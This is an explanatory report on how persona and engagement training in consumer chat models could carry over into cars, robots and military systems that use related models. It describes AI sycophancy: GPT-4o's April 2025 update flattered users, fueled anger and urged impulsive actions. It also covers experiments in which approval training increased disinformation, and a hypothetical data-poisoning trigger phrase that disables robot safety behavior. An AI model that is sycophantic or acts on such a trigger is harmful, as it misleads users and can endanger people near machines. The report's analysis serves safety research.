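# Using one foundation model for both entertainment products and safety-critical control

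## What is shared when one model serves chat and control

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. Chatbots are the most familiar use, but companies also use foundation models for cars and robots. The robotaxi company Waymo used Google's Gemini to train part of its driving system. Google offers robot developers a Gemini model that plans robots' tasks, and Tesla puts xAI's chatbot Grok in its cars. Some of these functions are safety-critical, meaning their failure can injure or kill people.

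Training meant for the chat product may change how the machine behaves. A company that tunes a chatbot to be warm or funny changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. If a car's control system uses the same weights, or weights descended from them, the change could also affect how the car drives. This is called carry-over, meaning a change in one use of a model that comes from training or instructions meant for another use. How much carry-over is possible depends on what the two products share, which ranges from a single running model to little more than a method for building one.

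### How a base model becomes a chatbot with a character

Development starts with pretraining, in which the developer trains a model on an enormous quantity of books, web pages, code and forum threads to predict how each text continues. The result is a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a base model completing a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference and David, who wants the same job, writes a lukewarm one. Continuing such a story plausibly requires some representation of what David wants. A base model therefore learns to write as a great many characters. A persona is a stable style and character of this kind, set by training or by instructions.

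Next, in post-training, the developer takes dialogues between a user and an assistant and uses example answers or rewards to adjust the weights so that good answers become more likely. Marks and colleagues describe this stage as refining one of the model's many characters, "the Assistant", including its personality, sense of humor, preferences and goals. On their account, this is the stage where a consumer persona enters the model, though they are unsure how complete the explanation is.

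Companies deliberately train personality into their chat models. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes "character training" at the leading laboratories, which aims for a more engaging and relatable style as well as traits such as curiosity. For example, *Grok 4.1* (2025) announces a new version of xAI's chatbot. xAI used reinforcement learning, a method that raises the probability of high-scoring outputs, to optimize the model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment together. Personality can't be checked against an answer key, so xAI used other AI models to do the scoring. In blind comparisons on live traffic, the new version beat the old one 64.78% of the time.

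A company can also change a model's behavior without any training, by using a system prompt. This is text that the operator places ahead of the conversation, often out of the user's sight, to tell the model what role to play and which rules to follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a chain of command for instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users. A few words in a system prompt can have a large effect. In July 2025, xAI blamed a run of antisemitic output from Grok on system-prompt text about not being afraid to offend people, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded on his weblog.

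A system prompt does not change a model's weights, and its direct effect ends when the operator deletes it. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, part of a course on post-training, prompting works surprisingly well but is not stable, whereas character training puts traits into the weights used in every conversation. A robot maker that licenses a post-trained chat model can therefore write its own sober system prompt, but the model will still have its trained character.

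The robot maker can go further and fine-tune the model, which means continuing to train it on a smaller, more specific dataset. Whether this replaces the chat persona or only covers it has to be tested, but there is some evidence on how firmly the persona is fixed beforehand. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three open models to play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity. In all three, the main direction of variation ran from roles close to the usual assistant, such as reviewer or consultant, to roles such as bard or ghost. They concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default persona. They could also examine the base model for one of the three, Gemma 2 27B, and found nearly the same directions there.

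The experiments involved only text, but they suggest that two products built from one base model inherit the same set of possible characters, and that each product's own post-training determines which character is the default.

### Why a moving machine cannot wait for a chat reply

A control loop is a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that steers a machine. In a car, the software reads the sensors, compares the car's position and speed with the intended path, sends a correction to the steering and brakes, and starts again. Each pass corrects errors left over from the last one. If the loop runs often enough, it can hold a lane with fairly crude decisions, but even excellent decisions can fail if they arrive late.

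If a language model takes one second to reply, a car moving at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) travels 30 metres before the reply can have any effect. During a 20-millisecond control cycle, it travels 0.6 metres. Hard braking on a dry road, at roughly 8 metres per second squared, stops this car in about 56 metres, so waiting one second before braking would increase the stopping distance by more than half. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car.

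Large models have trouble meeting such deadlines. *UniFS* (2026) reports that robot systems with a large vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and produces text) in the control loop reach only 1 to 10 control steps per second. At that rate, the example car would travel 3 to 30 metres per step. The common remedy is to split the work between two models. *When to Ask for Help* (Zhang, 2026) describes published robot systems that pair a slow model running 2 to 4 times per second with a fast one running 30 to 90 times per second. The car would then travel 7.5 to 15 metres between slow decisions and about 0.3 to 1 metre between fast ones.

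Speed is only one reason for the split. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes vision-language models as too slow for real-time control and lacking sufficient spatial awareness on their own. Faster chips would help with speed but might do little for spatial awareness.

The gap in speed also varies between systems that use large models. Zhang timed a robot model named FiS-VLA, in which the slow and fast parts share one network of 7 billion parameters, on a single consumer graphics card. Refreshing the slow part took 52 milliseconds, and producing one fast action took 55. RoboICL, at the other extreme, calls an unmodified language model over the internet. Zhang estimates from its reported timings that one slow call takes about a thousand times as long as one fast action. In most current systems, the large model plans and faster software controls,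 but this division is an engineering choice with exceptions.

### Planners, controllers and models that output actions

Most systems use one of two designs or combine them. In one, a slower model called the planner decides what the machine should do next and outputs a command, such as a destination or a named skill. Faster software called the controller then turns that command into motion.

Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, explain how developers connect Google's planning model to a robot. A developer registers the robot's lower-level functions as "tools", which the model can call much as a chatbot calls a search engine, and streams video, audio or text to the model. In their demonstration, a person asks Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, for a snack. The model calls Spot's functions for navigation and for moving its arm, and Spot's own software moves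 the joints. The model also uses the video to judge whether each step is complete before starting the next. The same weights therefore produce both the model's conversation with the person and its choice of the robot's next task.

Some companies add more layers. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot with a slow layer that interprets language and sequences goals, one that sets joint targets 200 times per second, and one for balance and contact that runs 1,000 times per second.

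The alternative is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and instructions and directly outputs the robot's or vehicle's actions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists its parts: a visual encoder that converts camera images into numbers, a language model that combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder that produces the motor command. Some VLAs use the language model's ordinary text output as the decoder. Google's RT-2, from 2023, treated robot actions as extra words in the model's vocabulary. Others attach a separate action module. The robot model π0 uses the small vision-language model PaliGemma as its backbone and a separate component to generate smooth motion.

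The usual training method for VLAs is imitation. Developers collect recordings of skilled operators and adjust the weights θ to minimize

L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, l) ]

Here l is the instruction, o₁ to oₜ are the observations so far, aₜ is the operator's action at time t, and π_θ is the probability the model assigns to that action. E is the average over all recordings. The formula has the same form as the one for pretraining, with actions in place of words. It measures how closely the model matches the operator's actions and has no term for tone or character. An earlier persona could fade or persist, depending on how much this training changes the weights. The change may be small, since Li and colleagues note that the standard way to adapt a large VLA to a new task leaves most of its weights frozen.

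Many VLAs gain speed by predicting a batch of future actions, called an action chunk, in a single pass. Suppose a model needs 200 milliseconds per pass and outputs ten actions each time. The machine then receives 50 actions per second, but the model takes in new images only five times per second, and the example car would travel 6 metres between them. *Fast and Accurate* (2026) notes that, for robots in general, chunking raises the action rate but delays the reaction to anything unexpected.

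Google's robot range combines the two designs. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents a planner that can call a VLA as one of its tools, and a smaller VLA that runs on the robot to avoid network delay.

Waymo's system fits neither design neatly. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. Both feed a third component that generates the car's path, which a separate layer then checks, so the language model influences the car's path but does not control it alone. An earlier Waymo research model, EMMA (Waymo, 2024), was closer to a pure VLA and used Gemini to generate paths directly from sensor data.

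### Four degrees of sharing

"The same model in the chatbot and the car" can describe four different arrangements. In a shared service, both products call the same running model with different instructions. With a retrained chat model, a developer trains the post-trained chat model further to make the control model. With a shared base, both models start from the same base model, and the developers post-train them separately. With shared methods, the models have separate weights and share only techniques or data.

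Four things might carry over from one product to the other. Instructions are the text of system prompts. Post-trained traits are habits that post-training put into the weights, including the persona. Pretraining flaws are errors, biases or planted triggers that the model learned from its pretraining data. Design flaws are weaknesses in the architecture or the training recipe. The table shows where transfer is possible, but not how often it happens.

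| Degree of sharing | Instructions | Post-trained traits | Pretraining flaws | Design flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service | Only through common prompt text or a mix-up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retrained chat model | No | Whatever survives retraining | Yes, unless retraining removes them | Yes |
| Shared base | No | No direct route | Yes, unless post-training removes them | Yes |
| Shared methods | No | Only through common data or rewards | Only where pretraining data overlap | Yes, where the flawed technique is common to both |

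A shared service carries the most over from chat to control, because all of the chat model's trained habits are present when it controls the machine and only the instructions can suppress them. RoboICL comes close to this arrangement, since it turns an unmodified language model into a robot policy through prompts alone. But it is a research system, and no consumer product calls the same copy of the model.

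A system prompt is not part of a model's weights, so its instructions do not carry over when the model is retrained. But if a developer trains the model on answers it gave under a particular prompt, the behavior persists without the prompt and counts as a trait.

When two products share only a base model, traits can't pass directly from one to the other, but both can inherit problems from the pretraining data. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, point out that robot developers often don't fully know what data went into the models they adopt. They describe a possible attack, unrelated to either product's persona, in which someone plants text on the web so that a phrase such as "for testing only" switches off safety behavior in any robot model that inherits the planted data.

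Sharing only methods is mostly the safest option, but models with separate weights can still have a trait in common. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers fine-tuned language models on stories about human characters, with no assistant in them, and the characters' traits sometimes appeared in the models' assistant persona. Some were arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning bees after an unrelated trigger. The experiments covered only text, not robots, but they suggest that two teams who reuse one dataset could each end up with a trait that neither intended. Li and colleagues also describe recent efforts to train VLAs on human preferences, a method taken from chatbot training. Raters who favor what merely looks good could teach both kinds of model the wrong behavior.

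Public descriptions often don't specify how much is shared. Waymo writes that its vision-language model was "trained using Gemini" and fine-tuned on driving data. This could mean that the model is a retrained chat model or that it shares a base with one. It could even mean that the two share only methods, if Gemini produced training examples for a separate model. The difference matters a lot for the question of persona.

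### What consumer post-training adds

Any large model brings risks to control, whatever its history as a chatbot. It can be slow, misread a scene, or repeat an error from the web. The narrower question is what consumer post-training adds to them. Take one base model and post-train two copies. One copy gets the full consumer treatment, with a designed personality and engagement tuning, which is post-training that rewards what users like, return to or spend time on. The other gets plain post-training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Then give both the same control training, system prompt, controller and tasks. The quantity of interest is

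added risk = P(unsafe action | consumer post-training) − P(unsafe action | plain post-training)

If both copies mistake a plastic bag for a rock and brake hard, the difference in their errors doesn't change, but it increases if only the consumer copy speeds up because an impatient passenger complains. The difference could also be negative, for instance if long practice in ordinary conversation made the consumer copy better at working out what a frightened passenger means.

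Comparing the consumer copy with an untouched base model would mix the effect of personality with the effect of learning to follow instructions. Comparing it with a small, purpose-built driving network would test whether to use a language model in the car, which is a separate decision. A direct answer also requires measuring actions. A difference between the two copies' text answers is a reason to look for a difference in simulated or physical behavior, but it doesn't establish one, because control training may erase it and a controller may block its effects.

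## Consumer models in cars, robots and military systems today

As of December 2026, cars, robots and military networks all use models related to consumer chat models. In most cases that outsiders can check, the chat model talks, plans or writes, while other software handles control. Tesla has the longest public record, and its executives have claimed much more than the company has demonstrated. The table lists the main cases; "undisclosed" means that the company has not published which weights the control model started from.

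| Product | What the consumer model or its relative does | Degree of sharing | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok in Tesla cars | Talks, changes the route, operates cabin functions | Shared service | Product in use |
| Tesla's driving software | No known role for Grok | Nothing shown beyond shared methods | Company statements, press reports |
| Digital Optimus and Groktimus, which operate a computer | Grok plans, and a Tesla network moves the mouse | Undisclosed for the planner | Company statements, one broadcast |
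| Google's Gemini Robotics | Plans robots' tasks or outputs their actions | Retrained chat model or shared base, undisclosed | Technical report, demonstrations |
| Waymo's driving system | Interprets unusual scenes | Undisclosed | Company statements |
| Li Auto's driving model | Interprets scenes and spoken requests, outputs a path | Probably shared methods | Company statements |
| Chat models on US military networks | Office work and analysis | Close to a shared service, with some separately trained variants | Government and company announcements |

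### Grok in Tesla's cars

xAI gave Grok a character from the start. Fortune (2023) quoted the company's launch announcement, which promised "a bit of wit" and "a rebellious streak". Elon Musk controls xAI and runs Tesla, and the same announcement named Tesla as a company xAI would work with. As Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk’s latest blending of business interests puts his Grok AI chatbot*, reported, every new Tesla from July 12, 2025 came with Grok installed.

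At launch, Grok could not control the car. Mathews noted that it could not operate the windows or the air conditioning. InsideEVs reported that it sent no commands to the navigation system and left Tesla's older voice controls unchanged. Tesla wrote on its support page *Grok* that the assistant "does not issue commands to your vehicle".

According to the same page, owners can pick a personality, such as Storyteller or Unhinged. The car needs an internet connection, xAI processes the conversations, and owners who sign in can sync their chat history across devices. These details suggest that the car connects to the same chatbot service people use on their phones.

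The ban on commands lasted about five months. Tesla's 2025 holiday update let drivers add stops and change routes through Grok, according to *马斯克：Grok语音控制特斯拉FSD功能将在3个月左右推出* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Digital Citizen's *What Is Grok in Tesla and How Does It Work* lists the navigation commands as available from software version 2025.44.25, when Grok still could not change the music or climate settings. In July 2026, Tesla announced a summer update that added control of phone calls, music, air conditioning and the glovebox, according to IT之家's *特斯拉公布2026年夏季软件更新，Grok拓展车控能力、导航记忆偏好路线等* (2026).

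None of these functions steers or brakes, but navigation can indirectly affect steering. Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), drives the car along the navigation route while a person supervises. If the driver asks Grok for a new destination while FSD is on, the chatbot's output affects where the car turns. FSD still chooses the lane, the speed and when to go. A misheard address would probably delay the driver, but it is hard to see how it would cause a collision by itself.

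Musk has promised more direct commands. In June 2026 he estimated that voice control of FSD through Grok was about three months away. At the time, drivers had to use the indicator to make FSD take a different turn. With voice control, IT之家 wrote, they might ask the car to go to a hardware store and reverse into the space by its door.

In July, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, replied "Working on it" to a similar request from a Tesla owner. IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026) reported the exchange and noted that Tesla had set no release date.

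Neither man described the interface between Grok and FSD, which matters more for safety than the date does. Grok could send FSD a point on the map, a choice from a fixed menu of maneuvers, or free text. FSD might be able to refuse these requests, or it might have to follow them. A chat model that can only select a parking space has far less influence over the car than one that can tell the car to go at a junction.

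### Grok and the Optimus robot

Musk has also said for more than a year that Grok will go into Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reported that Musk repeated the plan at the launch of Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, one day after Grok posted attacks on Jews on X.

In September 2025, Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, posted a video in which an Optimus prototype answered spoken questions, offered to lead him to a kitchen and began to walk. Press reports identified the voice as Grok's. The video is evidence that the robot had a conversational system, but it does not establish that the language model chose the movement. A separate program could have recognized the request, or a person could have started the walk.

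xAI executives told investors in January 2026 that they wanted to build AI for robots like Optimus, according to Electrek's *Musk confirms xAI-Tesla joint ‘Digital Optimus’ project* (2026). That is a statement of intent, and it leaves open whether the robot would use Grok itself or a model built for the purpose.

### Digital Optimus: Grok as the planner

Musk presented a more specific design on March 11, 2026. Despite its name, Digital Optimus is software rather than a robot. It operates a computer by watching the screen, moving the mouse and pressing keys.

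Grok acts as planner and a network built by Tesla acts as controller in a system that operates a desktop computer. The network processes the last five seconds of screen video, along with the keyboard and mouse actions, and produces the next actions. Tesla North's *Elon Musk Unveils Digital Optimus* (2026) quotes Musk comparing Grok to "a much more advanced and sophisticated version of turn-by-turn navigation software". Musk also likened Tesla's network to instinctive thought and Grok to deliberate thought, a distinction he borrowed from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

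As Musk describes the system, Grok and the fast network have separate weights, and Grok sends the fast network instructions while the system runs. A trait trained into Grok could therefore change those instructions, even if the fast network contains nothing derived from Grok. Musk did not specify whether the planner would be the Grok that people chat with or a version retrained for this job, so it is unclear how much the planner would share with the chatbot.

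Musk said that Digital Optimus would run on AI4, the computer in newer Teslas, together with xAI's servers. Jain (2026), in *Elon Musk Says 'Digital Optimus' Works On All Tesla Cars*, quotes him as saying that "your car can do office work for you when not driving". Two programs can use one chip at different times without sharing weights, so the shared hardware is weak evidence of any carry-over to driving.

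Musk's account of the relationship between Tesla and xAI has changed with his interests. In September 2024 he wrote that Tesla had "no need to license anything from xAI" and that xAI's models were too large for the computers in Tesla's cars. Tesla shareholders had sued him that June, alleging that he had diverted staff and chips to xAI, and Electrek argues that keeping the companies apart helped his defense. By March 2026, Tesla had invested $2 billion in xAI, SpaceX had bought xAI, and SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, so integration had become a selling point. Electrek's article is openly hostile to Musk, but the sequence of events is a good reason not to treat Musk's statements from either year as technical disclosures.

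### The larger Grok model of June 2026

In June 2026, xAI began releasing a new model, Grok V9-Medium, to Tesla cars and X at the same time. Tech Times' *Grok V9 Rolls Into Tesla Cars and X* (2026) reports that it has 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as its predecessor. The joint release is further evidence that the car's assistant and the public chatbot are the same service.

Tech Times also reported that FSD was a separate system and that the new model did not change it. V9's size makes this plausible. At one byte per parameter, its weights would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a car's computer has. Running it on a remote server would make braking depend on the mobile network. But V9's size is not evidence against FSD using a much smaller model trained on Grok's outputs, which could fit in a car.

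### Groktimus and the meaning of "the same techniques"

On December 1, 2026, Tesla and SpaceX broadcast Groktimus, an AI system that grew out of Digital Optimus, playing the action game *Diablo IV*. The broadcast lasted three hours, according to the French site Numerama (Imperatrice, 2026, *L’IA de Tesla et SpaceX a passé trois heures à jouer*). The Chinese outlet QbitAI described a level-41 character fighting alongside three human players on the game's Hard setting (henry, 2026, *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！*). The system completed an objective and returned to town for the reward.

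The game is a harder test of speed than filling in a web form. Most computer-operating agents take a screenshot, choose an action, carry it out and repeat, and a character in *Diablo IV* can die during the pause. In henry's account, a fast network turns screen video into mouse and keyboard actions, while a larger Grok model handles tactics and the character's development. The system works only from the pixels on the screen, without access to the game's internal data. Some of this account matches Musk's post from March almost word for word, including the five seconds of video and Grok as "master conductor/navigator". The account may therefore repeat the plan rather than independently confirm what ran in December.

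Elluswamy explained on X that Groktimus uses the same techniques as FSD and Optimus to control a computer end to end, meaning that trained networks turn video into actions without hand-written rules in between. It would be easy to read this as "the game player and the car run the same model", but his words are compatible with at least three arrangements:

- Tesla trained separate networks with one recipe. The driving network learned from driving video and outputs steering and braking, while the game network learned from screen recordings and outputs clicks. This is sharing of methods only.
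- Both networks started from one pretrained network, and Tesla then trained each for its own task. This is a shared base.
- One network does both jobs, with a different output stage for each.

To show that the two systems share weights, Tesla would have to publish which trained network each one started from, or let outsiders compare their weights.

Elluswamy's job also makes the modest reading natural. He leads both self-driving and Optimus, according to *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解* (天天值得买, 2026), which covers his June talk at a computer-vision conference. Teams under one leader would probably use common methods whether or not they shared weights.

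Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, reports that version 15 of FSD, which first reached customers on November 21, has a new vision encoder. Tesla says it trained the encoder on millions of internet videos and that FSD, its Robotaxi service and Optimus all share it, but does not list Grok among them. The company also credits the encoder with a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions by drivers, although Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, points out that Tesla gives no baseline.

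Even if Groktimus's fast network turned out to use the same encoder as FSD, that would not bring Grok's persona into the car. The game player and the car would share the encoder, while Grok would sit above the game player as its planner. The persona would enter FSD's weights only if Tesla trained FSD from Grok or on Grok's outputs, and no public evidence shows that it has. The persona could also reach the car through instructions, if Tesla lets Grok direct FSD as Musk has promised.

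Some viewers doubted that the demonstration was genuine. According to henry, critics objected that the broadcast's panel of key presses and mouse positions proved only that inputs were reaching the game, and that a script or a person could have sent them. Members of a Korean online community thought they saw a person briefly take over. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026), an article in a South Korean technology newspaper, also mentions calls for technical verification. None of this is evidence of fakery, and Musk had warned two days earlier that the stream might be embarrassing. Time-stamped logs from the model, or a session on a computer supplied by outsiders, would answer most of the objections.

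The Groktimus demonstration, taken at face value, showed fast action in a video game. According to henry, Musk expects a physical Optimus to sit at a computer and play in 2027. If Tesla uses the same design, that would be the first of these demonstrations to link Grok's planning to a robot's movements.

### Google's robots and Waymo's cars

Google has published more about how it developed its robot models from Gemini. Its 2025 technical report on the first Gemini Robotics model describes a VLA in two parts. The larger part runs in the cloud and is a distilled version of the planning model, Gemini Robotics-ER, meaning a smaller model trained to reproduce its outputs. Google developed Gemini Robotics-ER from Gemini 2.0. The VLA's smaller part runs on the robot and produces the movements. Google measured a delay of about a quarter of a second from camera image to action.

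The Gemini Robotics model that outputs actions is descended from the Gemini family, whereas Grok is publicly known to serve only as an assistant and a planner at Tesla. But the phrase "developed from Gemini 2.0" leaves unclear whether Google retrained the version it had post-trained for chat or started from the base model beneath it. Distillation could also pass on a chat persona, since a student model can pick up habits that appear in its teacher's answers.

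Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, discloses less. It says the vision-language model in its driving system was "trained using Gemini" but has not explained what that means. It has also worked on a Gemini assistant for passengers. In December 2025, the software researcher Jane Manchun Wong found an unreleased system prompt for such an assistant in the code of Waymo's app. The prompt allowed the assistant to adjust the cabin's temperature, lighting and music. It also instructed the assistant to keep its identity distinct from the driving system and to avoid talking as if it were driving.

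A Waymo car with this assistant would contain two models related to Gemini, one that talks with passengers and one that helps interpret the road. The prompt separates their roles but doesn't affect whether their weights derive from the same earlier model, and passengers would have no way to tell whether they do.

### A Chinese carmaker with related cabin and driving models

Li Auto builds both its cabin assistant and its driving model in-house. The assistant runs on a language model called Mind GPT. In March 2025, Li Auto presented MindVLA, a VLA for driving, and said it had designed and trained the model's language component from scratch to suit the car. Later that year it began delivering a VLA driving system that accepts spoken requests, such as to go faster or pull over.

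If Li Auto's description is accurate, its two models have separate weights but probably share methods and perhaps some training data. That puts the company at the low end of the scale for carry-over through weights. Yet its driving model takes requests directly from passengers, which Tesla has so far only promised for Grok and FSD. How much two models share therefore doesn't determine how much influence a conversation has over the car.

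### Chat models on US military networks

"The Pentagon uses Grok" could refer to office work, decision support or control. In office work, a model drafts text or code, such as a summary of a travel policy, and a person reads it. In decision support, it sorts intelligence or suggests options that an officer may act on. In control, its output moves a vehicle or a weapon, for example by changing a drone's course. Almost everything the US Defense Department has announced about consumer-derived models concerns office work or decision support.

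In July 2025, the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December 2025, the department opened GenAI.mil, a site where its roughly three million personnel can use chat models for unclassified work, starting with Google's Gemini. Later that month, the department announced an agreement to add xAI's Grok, and in February 2026 OpenAI announced the addition of ChatGPT.

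These government editions run in separate, restricted cloud systems, so soldiers and the public do not use the same running copy of a model. But copies with the same weights have the same trained behavior wherever they run, so this arrangement is close to a shared service. Some suppliers also change the model. In June 2025, Anthropic announced a set of models called Claude Gov, which it said refuse less often when handling classified material. At least part of their post-training therefore differs from that of the public Claude, though Anthropic did not publish the differences.

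Few findings from government tests of Grok are public. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that officials at the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, considered Grok sycophantic and too easy to manipulate or corrupt with faulty or biased data. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy or safety, is the kind of trait that consumer training might produce. This evidence is second-hand, though, and it comes from a civilian agency and concerns text answers. The Pentagon agreed the same month to allow Grok on classified systems.

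Drones bring chat models closest to control. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that SpaceX and xAI had entered a $100 million Pentagon contest for software that turns spoken orders into commands for drone swarms. Other companies' entries used OpenAI's technology to convert a commander's words into digital instructions, while other software would fly the drones. Bloomberg did not report a deployed system. Translating an order is still a step in the chain of control. If the model turns "hold at the river" into an instruction to cross it, the drones may cross even though the flight software is working correctly.

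In early 2026, when OpenAI described its agreement with the department for classified work, it said that its models would run only in the cloud and argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. This argument is sound for a controller, which cannot wait for a network connection, but weaker for a planner. Google's first Gemini Robotics model ran most of its neural network in the cloud while a robot moved, and a planner that only sets goals can tolerate much longer delays.

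## What training for engagement, warmth, role-play and humor does to a model

Training a chatbot's style can also change its accuracy, refusals and recommendations. The evidence for this is good for warmth and role-play, mixed for training on an audience's approval, and very thin for humor. Nearly all of it comes from text answers, and none comes from a physical machine. It therefore covers only the first step from chat product to machine, in which a company changes weights that a control model may later inherit.

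### How user approval becomes a training signal

A developer can record approval as a rating, such as a thumbs-up on one answer, or as a comparison, in which a user or paid rater picks the better of two answers. It can also record retention, meaning whether people come back. Ratings and comparisons are easier to train on because they apply to particular answers. Someone may return the next day because of one good joke, an unfinished task or a free evening, so the developer has to guess which answers contributed.

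Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model tries, which is far more than people can supply. Developers therefore often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human judgments. For comparisons, a common choice is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If one answer leads by one point, it predicts that about 73% of people will choose that answer. The reward model then scores answers that no person has read. If the raters slightly favored answers that agreed with them, the reward model will probably score agreement highly too.

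User approval can also shape a model without being part of the training reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes small pre-release trials in which some users get the candidate model and the company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A company that keeps releasing whichever candidate users like best is selecting for approval.

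The usual training objective is to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward. The model in training is π, and π₀ is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have drifted from the old ones, and τ sets the price of drifting. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, give the solution:

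π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / τ ) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer's probability grows or shrinks exponentially with its reward, and a smaller τ makes the change larger.

An invented example shows how this can remove a safety warning. A driver asks a chatbot how to fit a temporary spare wheel. Answer A explains the steps and warns the driver to stay below 80 km/h. Answer B is friendlier and leaves the warning out. A quality score gives A 0.9 and B 0.7, while an engagement score gives A 0.3 and B 0.8. The company trains on

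reward = quality + λ × engagement

Answer A's reward is 0.9 + 0.3λ and answer B's is 0.7 + 0.8λ, so B's reward is higher when λ exceeds 0.4. Suppose the model initially gives A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and τ is 0.1.

| λ | Reward for A | Reward for B | How often the trained model gives B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 1.08 | 1.18 | 23% |
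| 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 69% |

The warning disappears because it comes in the less engaging answer, even though nobody at the company has decided that warnings are bad. Raising τ to 0.5 would limit the damage at λ = 1 by holding B's share to 17%. But the penalty also limits good changes, so at λ = 0 the same τ would leave B's share at 7% instead of 1%.

The threshold also depends on how much the omission lowers the quality score. If B's quality were 0.3, B would win only once λ passed 1.2. A quality score written for a chat product might reasonably deduct little for the missing warning, since the speed limit is usually printed on the wheel. The same omission could be much more serious in a plan that a machine carries out directly.

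### Models trained on approval

Something like a rise in λ happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its models, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update reached all users by April 25 and made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

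Early on, the company judged that several changes, including the new reward and changes to the model's memory of past chats, had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first statement on the episode, which blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in the trial liked the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so a model that gave ordinary users bad but agreeable advice could pass them. Two days after the rollout, the company changed the system prompt, which reduced much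 of the harm, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

This account is credible because it embarrasses the company that wrote it. It shows that a sycophantic model can pass a major laboratory's tests. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up data caused the problem, because the company made several changes at once and published no measurements of their separate effects.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran a more controlled experiment on approval. They used two open 8-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. The model wrote two versions of each item, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second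 variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The models' prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

The largest change appeared in Qwen's social media posts. After Qwen was trained with comments, the simulated audience preferred its posts to the untrained model's about 57.5% of the time. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The abstract reports this as a 188.6% increase, which is correct but makes a rise of about three posts in a hundred sound larger than it is. Some of the errors were also small, such as a post that raised the death toll of a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, from at least 78 to 80.

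On the same task, however, disinformation in Llama's posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though the audience liked the posts more. Both models became somewhat worse in the other two tasks. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, and disinformation in its campaign statements rose from 5.08% to 6.41%.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by facts such as age and income instead of by biographies. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims still increased, by 19% and 18% on average relative to the untrained models. Campaign disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

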